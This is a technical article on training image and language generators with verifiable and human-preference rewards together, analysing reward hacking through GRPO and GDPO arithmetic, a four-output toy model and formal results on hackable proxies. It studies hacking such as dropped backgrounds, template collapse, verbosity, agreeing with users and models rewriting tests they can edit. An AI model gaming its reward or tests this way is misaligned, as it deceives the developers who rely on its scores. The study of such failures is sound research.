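# Training generative models on verifiable and human-preference rewards together: effects on reward hacking and limits over long training

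## Verifiable rewards, preference rewards and reward hacking

After a generative model has learned from many examples to produce text, pictures or other media, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. A preference reward comes from a second model that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. Training on both together is one remedy for reward hacking, a common failure in which the reward keeps rising while the outputs get worse.

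Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what its designers wanted it to measure. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on a reward of 1 if the picture contained the objects named in the prompt, in the right number and colours, and 0 if it did not. The generators learned to pass this check, but they often also learned to leave out the background and show the objects in bare, simplified scenes. This could begin very early in training. Plain backgrounds did not lower the reward. When the researchers added a human preference score to the object check, richer scenes came back.

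### How a reward changes a generative model

A generative model has no single answer to a prompt. It spreads probability over all possible outputs and draws one of them. In reinforcement learning this distribution is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$. A language model arrives at this probability by multiplication: the probability of the first token (a word or piece of a word), times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

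$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

a rule that Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in this form. The last factor is the direction that makes output $y$ more likely. The factor in front of it is the reward minus a baseline $b$, roughly the score one would expect for that prompt. An output that beats the baseline becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less likely. This difference between score and expectation is the advantage.

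Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a cheap way of finding the baseline. The AI company DeepSeek used it for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The policy answers the same prompt several times, 16 times in DeepSeek's case, and each answer competes with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6.

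An image generator also has a policy, though this is less obvious. Modern generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. Each step can be treated as a decision. The situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, the action is the slightly cleaner picture that follows, and the reward comes only when the picture is finished. For the update rule to work, every step must have several possible outcomes with known probabilities. In flow-matching models, now a common type, each step has only one possible outcome, because the initial noise determines everything that comes after. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding a little fresh noise at each step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. Each step is then drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute, and GRPO can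 favour the steps that led to better-than-average pictures.

### Rewards from an automatic check

A verifiable reward is a score computed by an automatic check. In mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and the check compares that answer with the known solution. In programming, the check compiles the code and runs it against test cases. Pictures have no answer key, so their checks rely on other vision models.

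*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a standard object test for image generators that other researchers later turned into a training reward. Its prompts fill short templates, such as "a photo of a [COLOR] [OBJECT]", from a list of 80 kinds of object and 11 colours. An object detector finds and outlines the objects in the picture. The program then counts them and compares the centres of their bounding boxes to decide whether one is left of, right of, above or below another. To check colour, it crops the picture to the object, paints everything around the object grey, and has a second model pick the best-fitting colour word. The picture scores 1 if every element is right and 0 otherwise. The grey paint makes the colour check more accurate but also removes the scenery from that check, and the prompts do not mention scenery.

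Some training set-ups give partial rewards between 0 and 1. Under the counting rule of Liu and colleagues, a picture with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75. For prompts about position or colour, an image gets part of the reward for having the right number of objects. Their reward for written text uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the letters in an image. It equals $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the text in the picture into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A sign that reads OPEM instead of OPEN earns 0.75.

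A verifiable reward checks a question that has a definite answer, but the check can be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with human annotators on 1,200 images and found 83% agreement, against 88% between annotators. GenEval made errors on objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art. These errors matter more as generators improve. *EPIC* (2026) reports an audit of 227 images that GenEval had failed, in which the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct. GPT-5.5 can err too, and when a system passes most prompts, an unusually large share of its recorded failures will be GenEval's mistakes. Even so, a policy that gains the last few points on GenEval is probably learning what the detector accepts as much as anything about objects.

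### Rewards from human preferences

A preference reward is a score from a model trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick one. Researchers then fit a scoring function $r$ to these choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance of a choice to the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

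Here $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Equal scores give an even chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, stress that such data can determine only the differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A preference score of 22, unlike a GenEval score of 1, is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score.

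Work on images often uses two preference models, HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore. HPS takes a prompt and a picture and predicts how likely a person is to prefer that picture among several candidates. PickScore makes a similar prediction. It builds on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text, and was trained on human choices between pictures generated from the same prompt. Both models combine faithfulness to the prompt and visual appeal into one number. For text, a language model often replaces the human annotators. DeepSeek, for example, trained its reward for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

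### How each kind goes wrong

A verifiable reward measures one property precisely and does not depend on anything else. If it checks only whether a picture contains the requested objects, two pictures that pass score the same, even if one looks much cruder. A preference reward reflects far more properties, but it is an estimate that is accurate only for outputs similar to those the annotators compared. Those outputs typically come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, and training moves the policy away from them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model's training data hardly covered, where the score depends mostly on surface features that used to accompany quality.

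In images, the hacks follow this division fairly closely. When the reward was an object check, Liang and colleagues saw missing backgrounds and repetitive structures. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) shows images in which text takes up more of the space as training continues. Preference rewards preserve the backgrounds but narrow the style. Liang and colleagues describe a collapse into recurring colours and visual templates. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports people appearing in images when the prompt mentioned none, and a drift towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a style. A preference model can also favour images that contradict the prompt. In an example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), the prompt requested a black-and-white image, but HPSv3, a later version of HPS, scored a colour image above a black-and-white one. The policy trained on HPSv3 learned the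 same bias.

Language models show a similar split. Wang and colleagues list long-windedness, agreement with whatever the user believes, an authoritative tone and eye-catching formatting as typical results of preference rewards. Verifiable rewards encourage a model to guess the answer and invent reasoning to support it, or to rewrite the tests if it can edit files. In a milder case, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which trained on rule-based rewards alone, became very good at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. As with the missing background, the model still produced correct answers while something the reward didn't check got worse.

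Findings differ on which kind of reward leads to worse hacking. Liang and colleagues find that hacking is typically more severe with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek, however, did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to hacking in large-scale training. Both findings can hold if the severity of hacking depends on how much of the goal the check covers. Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem covers most of what one wants, but checking that a giraffe is the right colour covers only a small part of what one wants from a picture.

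### The KL penalty

The usual brake on reward hacking is the KL penalty. It lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

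The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the reference model. With a preference reward, the penalty keeps the policy where the scorer is still accurate. With a verifiable reward, it instead keeps the policy drawing backgrounds, because the policy stays near a reference model that already draws them.

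The reference policy can be updated during training. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, which limits how far the policy can move between replacements but not over the whole run. The penalty also slows training, and Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent language-model projects have dropped it when training with rule-based rewards. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) leaves it out of its image experiments to speed up training, except on GenEval, where results got worse without it.

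### Why detection needs a held-out measure

None of these failures is visible in the training reward, because it rises both when the pictures improve and when the policy finds a shortcut. A held-out measure helps to detect them. This is a measure of quality that is not part of the training reward, such as a different scoring model or a person who looks at the pictures. Fresh prompts do not help as long as the same program scores the results.

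The Flow-GRPO experiments show how much reward hacking can stay hidden. Liu and colleagues trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards in turn, with and without the KL penalty. They then evaluated the results with several held-out measures, including DeQA, a model that rates distortion and damage in an image, and ImageReward, another model of human preference.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the training reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
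|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | – | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| OCR | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| OCR | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The two GenEval runs reached the same score on the training reward, and one of them had ruined its image quality on the way.

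The PickScore rows do not show that, without the penalty, different random starting points led to nearly identical pictures in a single style. Liu and colleagues suspect that the held-out measures overlap too much with PickScore to register any damage. DeQA and ImageReward also judge one picture at a time, so a lack of variety between pictures cannot lower them. *GDRO* (2026) reports a related overlap: a score for how well the picture matches the prompt went up as the hacking of GenEval got worse. The researchers dropped that score from their correction for hacking on GenEval and kept the ones for coherence and style. Whether a measure counts as held-out thus depends on the experiment. PickScore, for example, is the training reward in the table above and the outside check in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*.

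In that second role, PickScore shows the typical course of a long run. It first rose with the training reward, then stalled or even fell while the training reward levelled off or began to fluctuate. Over-optimisation, the phase in which the training reward still rises while true quality falls, began around the middle of training in the unprotected runs of *GRPO-Guard*.

Studies disagree on whether the KL penalty prevents over-optimisation or only delays it. Liu and colleagues argue that it does more than early stopping would, because the penalised run reaches the same GenEval score with its quality intact, only later. Liang and colleagues conclude that it mainly changes the timescale, because their runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they had reached comparable rewards. Liu and colleagues' claim deserves more weight for runs of the length tested, because it is based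 on measurements rather than a judgement of how the pictures looked. Those measurements do not settle what happens in longer runs, and the Flow-GRPO paper reports that some prompts still produced hacking with the penalty in place.

### Two ways of mixing rewards

Adding a second reward is another way to limit reward hacking, and the two rewards can be mixed per sample or per prompt. In per-sample mixing, both rewards score every output and the scores are combined. In per-prompt mixing, each prompt carries only one of the two kinds of reward. *Flow-OPD* (2026) uses both methods. Its baseline run alternated between GenEval, OCR and PickScore prompts in a 3:1:1 ratio, with each reward scoring only its own prompts, and the researchers added DeQA's score to the existing reward with equal weight. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training mixed mainly per prompt, with rule-based rewards for reasoning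 questions and preference rewards for general ones.

The choice between per-sample and per-prompt mixing matters a good deal for the missing background. Under per-sample mixing, a giraffe on a blank backdrop passes the object check but gets a lower preference score than a giraffe in a landscape from the same group of pictures. Under per-prompt mixing, the preference reward applies only to other prompts, so no score penalizes the blank backdrop. The preference reward then helps preserve the landscape only to the extent that what the model learns on those other prompts carries over to the giraffe prompt.

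## How a second reward changes the update, and when it prevents hacking rather than delaying it

The simplest form of per-sample mixing adds the two scores and computes each output's advantage from the sum. An image that passes the object check and has a preference score of 0.30 gets a reward of 1.30. In *Flow-DPPO*, Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write the advantage for image generators in the same group-relative form used for language models, so the arithmetic is the same for images and text.

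### One group, two rewards

A verifier that scores only 0 or 1 gives outputs different rewards only when some pass and others fail. If all four pictures in a group pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. When the verifier is the only reward, such a group has no effect on the policy.

Adding a preference score lets the group affect the update again, and the effect can be large even when the scores barely differ. Suppose all four pictures pass and their summed rewards are 1.30, 1.31, 1.29 and 1.30. The mean is 1.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the second picture gets an advantage of about +1.4, the third gets about −1.4, and the other two get zero. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the second picture's lead of 0.01 over the first means that people would prefer it only 50.25% of the time. Yet its advantage is not far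 below the 1.7 that the only correct answer among four received in the earlier example.

The same lead has much less effect when the verifier passes some pictures and fails others. If the first two pass and the last two fail, the sums are 1.30, 1.31, 0.29 and 0.30, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the advantages are 0.99, 1.01, −1.01 and −0.99. The lead of 0.01 now produces a difference in advantage of 0.02, about a seventieth of the difference it produced in the tied group.

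Lowering the weight of the preference reward changes the advantages only in groups that the verifier splits. In a tied group, cutting the weight to a tenth shrinks the differences to 0.001, but it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages are still +1.4 and −1.4. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only once the differences are about as small as the constant.

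Under this normalisation, once nearly every output passes the verifier, the preference score drives most of the training. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result. If each output has a 95% chance of passing and groups contain 16 outputs, every output passes in 44% of groups, and in those groups the preference score alone sets the direction of the update. At a pass rate of 99%, the share is 85%. Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes the share higher for the same average pass rate. The balance between the two rewards therefore shifts during training even if the reward weights stay fixed. Per-prompt mixing has a similar effect, because verifiable prompts that the policy always passes stop contributing and the updates come from the preference prompts.

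When every output in a group fails the verifier, the summed reward still favours the one with the highest preference score. If none of four pictures contains the requested giraffe, for example, it favours the prettiest landscape at full strength. On hard prompts, the policy may therefore learn to produce attractive pictures that don't meet the request. One remedy, which several language-model projects use, is to let the preference score rank only outputs that received the same verdict from the verifier.

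### Normalising each reward separately

In the split group, the verifier dominates because its scores vary much more than the preference scores. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO on several rewards can optimise one of them while the others get worse, and it reweights each reward by the variance of its values so that all contribute evenly. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. With two outputs and two 0/1 rewards, the pairs of sums (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give the same two advantages, so an output that leads by two gets no more credit than one that leads by one.

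Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \frac{v_i - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{std}(v)} + \frac{p_i - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{std}(p)},$$

where $v$ stands for the verifier's scores and $p$ for the preference scores. A last step normalises the advantages again over the whole batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. In the two-output example, a lead on both rewards now has twice the advantage of a lead on one.

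GDPO can still give outputs zero advantage when their total rewards tie. For example, if three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel at equal weights. Liu and colleagues mention this case but expect non-zero advantages.

Applying both methods to the pictures above gives the following advantages (before GDPO's batch step).

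| Verifier's verdicts | Summed rewards | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| all pass | 1.30, 1.31, 1.29, 1.30 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| first two pass | 1.30, 1.31, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.99, 1.01, −1.01, −0.99 | 1.00, 2.41, −2.41, −1.00 |
| all fail | 0.30, 0.31, 0.29, 0.30 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |

In tied groups, GDPO amplifies tiny preference differences just as the other method does. It also amplifies them in split groups, where a preference lead of 0.01 now raises the advantage by 1.41 instead of 0.02, compared with 2 for passing the check rather than failing it. GDPO is easier to control in one respect, because it applies the weights after normalising, so a preference weight of 0.1 does reduce the advantages in a tied group to ±0.14. But if nearly every group in the batch is tied, as happens when the verifier is saturated, the batch normalisation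 step scales those advantages back up, and training would again depend mostly on the preference reward.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics, programming and calling software tools. In the tool-calling runs, one reward was for a correct call and the other for following the required format. In mathematics, the second reward was 1 if the answer stayed within 4,000 tokens. The table gives some of the results. The mathematics runs were tested on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

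| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
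| | answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO beats GRPO in every row, though on AIME neither method recovers the accuracy the model had before training, when it could write longer answers. In the training curves of the smallest mathematics model, the policy reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered and, under GDPO, kept improving until training ended at 500 steps. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply.

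Some recent projects don't divide by the standard deviation, which would also stop a lead of 0.01 from becoming an advantage of 1.4. In the tool-calling runs, this variant learned to make correct calls but got the format right 0% of the time.

Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With that rule, GDPO brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 57.7% on AIME, above its starting score, while GRPO reached 53.3%.

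These experiments used only rule-based rewards, so they don't show how GDPO behaves with a learned preference score that the policy can exploit. *APE* (2026) comes closer to that case by applying GDPO to a system that rewrites prompts for image generation and editing, with a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) scoring the results. Better normalisation only makes training follow the two rewards more faithfully, so whether it helps depends on which outputs the rewards score highest.

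### A model with four outputs

We can examine that question through to the end of training with a toy model, which uses invented numbers, not experimental results. The model treats a whole picture as a single choice and each prompt separately. Many methods for training on human feedback make the same simplification, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

Suppose the rewards are fixed and each training step multiplies the probability of every output by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. After many steps,

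$$\pi_s(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{s\, r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability and $s$ grows with the length of training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this idealisation as the baseline against which they measure real training. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use the same formula as a model of optimisation in general.

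A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ limits $s$ to $1/\beta$. The penalty subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_s/\pi_0)$ from the reward of each output, and by the formula this logarithm equals $s\,r(y)$ plus a constant. The penalised reward is therefore $(1-\beta s)\,r(y)$ plus a constant. As $s$ approaches $1/\beta$, the differences in penalised reward between outputs shrink to zero, and the model stops changing.

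Now let the policy have four possible outputs for a prompt that asks for a giraffe.

| Output | Starting probability | Verifier | Preference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, correct scene | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Blank background | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Rich but wrong | about 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stock template | 0.000001 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The verifier's score of 0.8 for the rich scene is an average over many pictures of this type, because a detector sometimes misses an object in a cluttered picture. The stock template is a generic, glossy composition that contains the giraffe. The preference model overrates it, but the policy almost never produces it at the start.

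When training uses the verifier alone, the rich scene starts out twice as probable as the blank background, but the blank background's probability relative to the rich scene's grows by a factor of $e^{0.2s}$. The two are equally probable when $e^{0.2s}=2$, at $s=3.5$. When training uses the sum of the two rewards, the rich scene's reward is 0.1 higher than the blank background's and it starts out more probable, so the blank background never catches up. The template's summed reward is 0.5 higher than the rich scene's, but the rich scene starts out 200,000 times as probable. The template overtakes it when $e^{0.5s}=200{,}000$, at $s=24.4$.

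| $s$ | Verifier alone: rich scene | Verifier alone: blank background | Sum: rich scene | Sum: blank background | Sum: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 73% | 22% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 21% | 79% | 84% | 16% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 4% | 96% | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| 25 | 1% | 99% | 42% | 2% | 56% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 6% | 0.1% | 94% |

The template eventually takes over the mixed run, but at $s=10$ the second reward appears to have solved the problem. At that point, the rich scene makes up 84% of pictures, the blank background is declining, and a sample of a thousand pictures would probably contain at most one template. Ten units of $s$ after reaching 9%, the template makes up almost all pictures. The average reward never falls, rising from 1.38 at $s=10$ to 1.44 at $s=20$ and 1.87 at $s=30$.

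Without the template, the rich scene wins for good, and its share approaches 100% as $s$ grows.

Combining the rewards also introduced the template hack. Under the verifier alone, the template and the blank background both score 1.0, so the template stays a hundred thousand times rarer however long training lasts. Only the preference score gives the template a higher reward than the others.

### Delay or prevention

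In this model, the moment at which a bad output overtakes a good one is

$$s^{*} = \frac{\log\big(\pi_0(\text{good})/\pi_0(\text{bad})\big)}{r(\text{bad})-r(\text{good})},$$

provided that the bad output starts out rarer and has the higher reward. The numerator contains a logarithm, so rarity buys little time. A template a thousand times rarer would overtake at $s=38.2$ instead of 24.4. The gap in the denominator matters more: halving it doubles the time.

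A second reward can shrink this gap, which delays the hack, or reverse its sign, which prevents it. If the preference score has a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the rich scene has a combined score of 1.10 and the blank background has 1.15. The blank background still wins, but at $s=13.9$ rather than at 3.5, as it does without the preference score. The rich scene scores higher only if the weight is above two thirds. Two experiments with the same pair of rewards and slightly different weights could thus look identical for most of a run, even though one ends in the hack and the other doesn't.

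Changing the weights on the two rewards can't prevent the template hack, because the template scores higher than the rich scene on both. Reweighting can remove a hack only if one of the rewards scores it lower than the intended output.

With fixed rewards and no limit on training, a mixture prevents hacking only if no reachable output beats the intended one on the combined score. Otherwise, the second reward changes the timing of the failure, and perhaps its form, but doesn't prevent it. A language model gives nearly every string a probability above zero, so in the idealised analysis everything is eventually reachable. In practice, a KL penalty, a fixed length of training or the small number of outputs sampled in a run may keep an output out of reach.

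A KL penalty and a second reward therefore work well together. With $\beta=0.1$, training settles at $s=10$, where the mixed run has 84% rich scenes and almost no templates, while the run on the verifier alone has 79% blank backgrounds. On the verifier alone, rich scenes never exceed 45% at any penalty strength. Adding the preference score creates a much better stopping point, and the penalty keeps the policy there if it is strong enough. With $\beta$ below 0.041, the limit on $s$ is above 24.4 and the template displaces the rich scene. Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did, raises this limit each time. With $\beta=0.1$ and two replacements, $s$ can reach 30.

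The criterion is hard to apply before a run because it requires knowing the combined score of outputs that the policy does not yet produce, and the preference model's errors are largest on those outputs. A search for high-scoring outputs can show that a mixture fails the criterion, but not that it meets it.

### Why unhackable rewards are so rare

The best-known formal treatment sets a stricter standard than this criterion. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy, the reward used in training, with the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

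$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward of a policy. They prove that if all randomised policies count, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Limiting attention to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy makes no difference.

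The four-output example shows why this is so demanding. If we leave out the template and assume that the true quality is 1 for the rich scene, 0.4 for the blank background and 0 for the wrong picture, the combined score ranks the three outputs in the same order as true quality. But a policy that always draws blank backgrounds has a higher average combined score than one that draws the rich scene 80% of the time and the wrong picture otherwise (1.30 against 1.24), and a lower average true quality (0.4 against 0.8). The pair is therefore hackable, even though training ends at the rich scene.

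In the idealised model, training never moves from the better of these policies to the worse one, because the true quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the training reward, which cannot be negative when both rank the outputs in the same order. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path that training takes, because reinforcement learning is too poorly understood to justify such an assumption. They also note that a hackable proxy doesn't have to lead to hacking. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible path. It remains an open question whether a particular mixture prevents hacking along the path that training actually takes.

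The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, and one of the paper's examples applies directly to adding a second reward. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable when each policy is just a choice of which rooms to clean, even though it still leaves out the kitchen. Adding a second reward can therefore prevent hacking even if the proxy still omits something that matters. In this example, it would not prevent hacking if the kitchen were worth more than the attic or the bedroom.

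Whether a policy counts as hacking also depends on which policy it is compared with. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. With the quality figures above, the starting policy averages 0.24 because most of its pictures are wrong. A policy that draws only blank backgrounds scores 0.4, so it would not count as hacking. This definition seems too lenient for judging a mixture of rewards, where the interesting comparison is with the best policy reached during training, but it does identify cases where training made the policy worse than it was at the start.

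### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes a stronger case against prevention. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but limited resources mean that they can't all be high at once. A robot optimises a fixed proxy that includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute, so the optimisation would not have converged.

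Under further conditions, the person's total utility falls without limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and the attributes left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough. A typical case is diminishing returns, where early gains in a rewarded attribute outweigh the losses in other attributes but later gains do not. In the content recommender example, the person values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two it includes, utility rises at first and then falls.

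The theorem holds whenever at least one attribute is left unrewarded. Read literally, it implies that a second reward only postpones the loss unless the two rewards together cover every attribute. The blank background fits this well. Scenery makes objects harder to detect, so it competes with the rewarded attribute, and training on the object check alone removes it. Adding a preference score rewards scenery but not variety between pictures, since both rewards judge one picture at a time. In the four-output model, too, the policy ends up drawing a single kind of picture, even when that picture is the right one.

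Two features of the model limit how far this carries over. If keeping an attribute takes nothing away from the rewarded ones, optimization doesn't reduce it, and some properties of a picture may be like that. The model also lets the robot make arbitrarily small trades, so there is always a state that scores slightly better but is slightly worse. With three outputs and no template, no such state exists, but an image generator can draw so many different pictures that small trades will usually be available. For a fixed pair of rewards and unlimited training, it is therefore safer to expect the second reward to delay hacking than to prevent it.

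Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The first is to hold fixed the attributes the proxy omits, which a KL penalty does crudely. The second is to update the proxy at intervals. If the proxy contains the attributes that matter most in the current state, and the robot does not waste resources, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements. Once the state has changed, a person has to choose the attributes again. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

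Including every attribute in the proxy would not be enough either. Cross and colleagues report Neth's criticism that proxies with missing attributes are only one kind of imperfect proxy, and then study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. A restaurant's system that rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction can end up sacrificing satisfaction entirely. The preference weight of 0.5 in the giraffe example is the same kind of error, since the mixture includes scenery but gives it too little weight.

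Cross and colleagues' result on finite worlds fits the template. If people regard no state as perfect, a proxy can lead to the worst outcome by overrating a single state, even if it is correct about all the others. In their example of a railway junction, the proxy matches human judgement on three settings of the switches but overrates the fourth, in which two trains collide. They stress that they prove only that such proxies exist. How often training on human preferences produces one is an empirical question.

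### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

In mathematics and programming, the counterpart of the blank background is a wrong response that passes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on verifiable rewards (RLVR is the usual abbreviation) makes such responses more common. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of responses that pass and $q$ the share of wrong ones among those that pass, so that the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. Training raises $p$. Correctness falls whenever

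$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

with the dots standing for rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as wrong responses displace correct ones among those that pass, and the right side is the gain from passing more often. If $p$ rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while $q$ rises from 0.10 to 0.25, for instance, correctness falls from 72% to 67.5% and the reward curve shows steady progress.

Moya and colleagues then prove that no monitor can detect hacking from the training record alone, where the record is everything training produces, including prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients. The record would be identical if some of the accepted responses were actually wrong. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce wrong responses without also reducing correct ones. This includes the KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the reference model.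 They get around this limit with audits, which are extra labels for whether an accepted response is really correct. In their language-model experiment, training on the verifier raised the reward while correctness fell, and the audit-based correction reversed this.

A preference score also adds information that the verifier doesn't record, which is the best theoretical argument for combining the two rewards. But the score doesn't measure correctness, so it helps to the extent that it ranks good outputs above bad ones among those that pass the verifier. People and preference models can probably notice when an image is missing its background. They are much less reliable at finding a flaw in a confident proof, and a preference model that rewards an authoritative tone may rank the flawed proof first. Combining the rewards should therefore protect against reward hacking better in image generation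 than in mathematics.

### Where real training departs from the model

If the verifier accepts the rich scene as reliably as the blank background, the idealised model predicts no hacking. Both have a reward of 1, so their ratio stays at two to one. Li and colleagues describe training in this ideal case as a filter that removes rejected outputs and leaves the mix of accepted ones unchanged. They point out that some studies of verifier errors find that policies only inherit the original model's hacks, as they would under the filter, while others find that training amplifies them.

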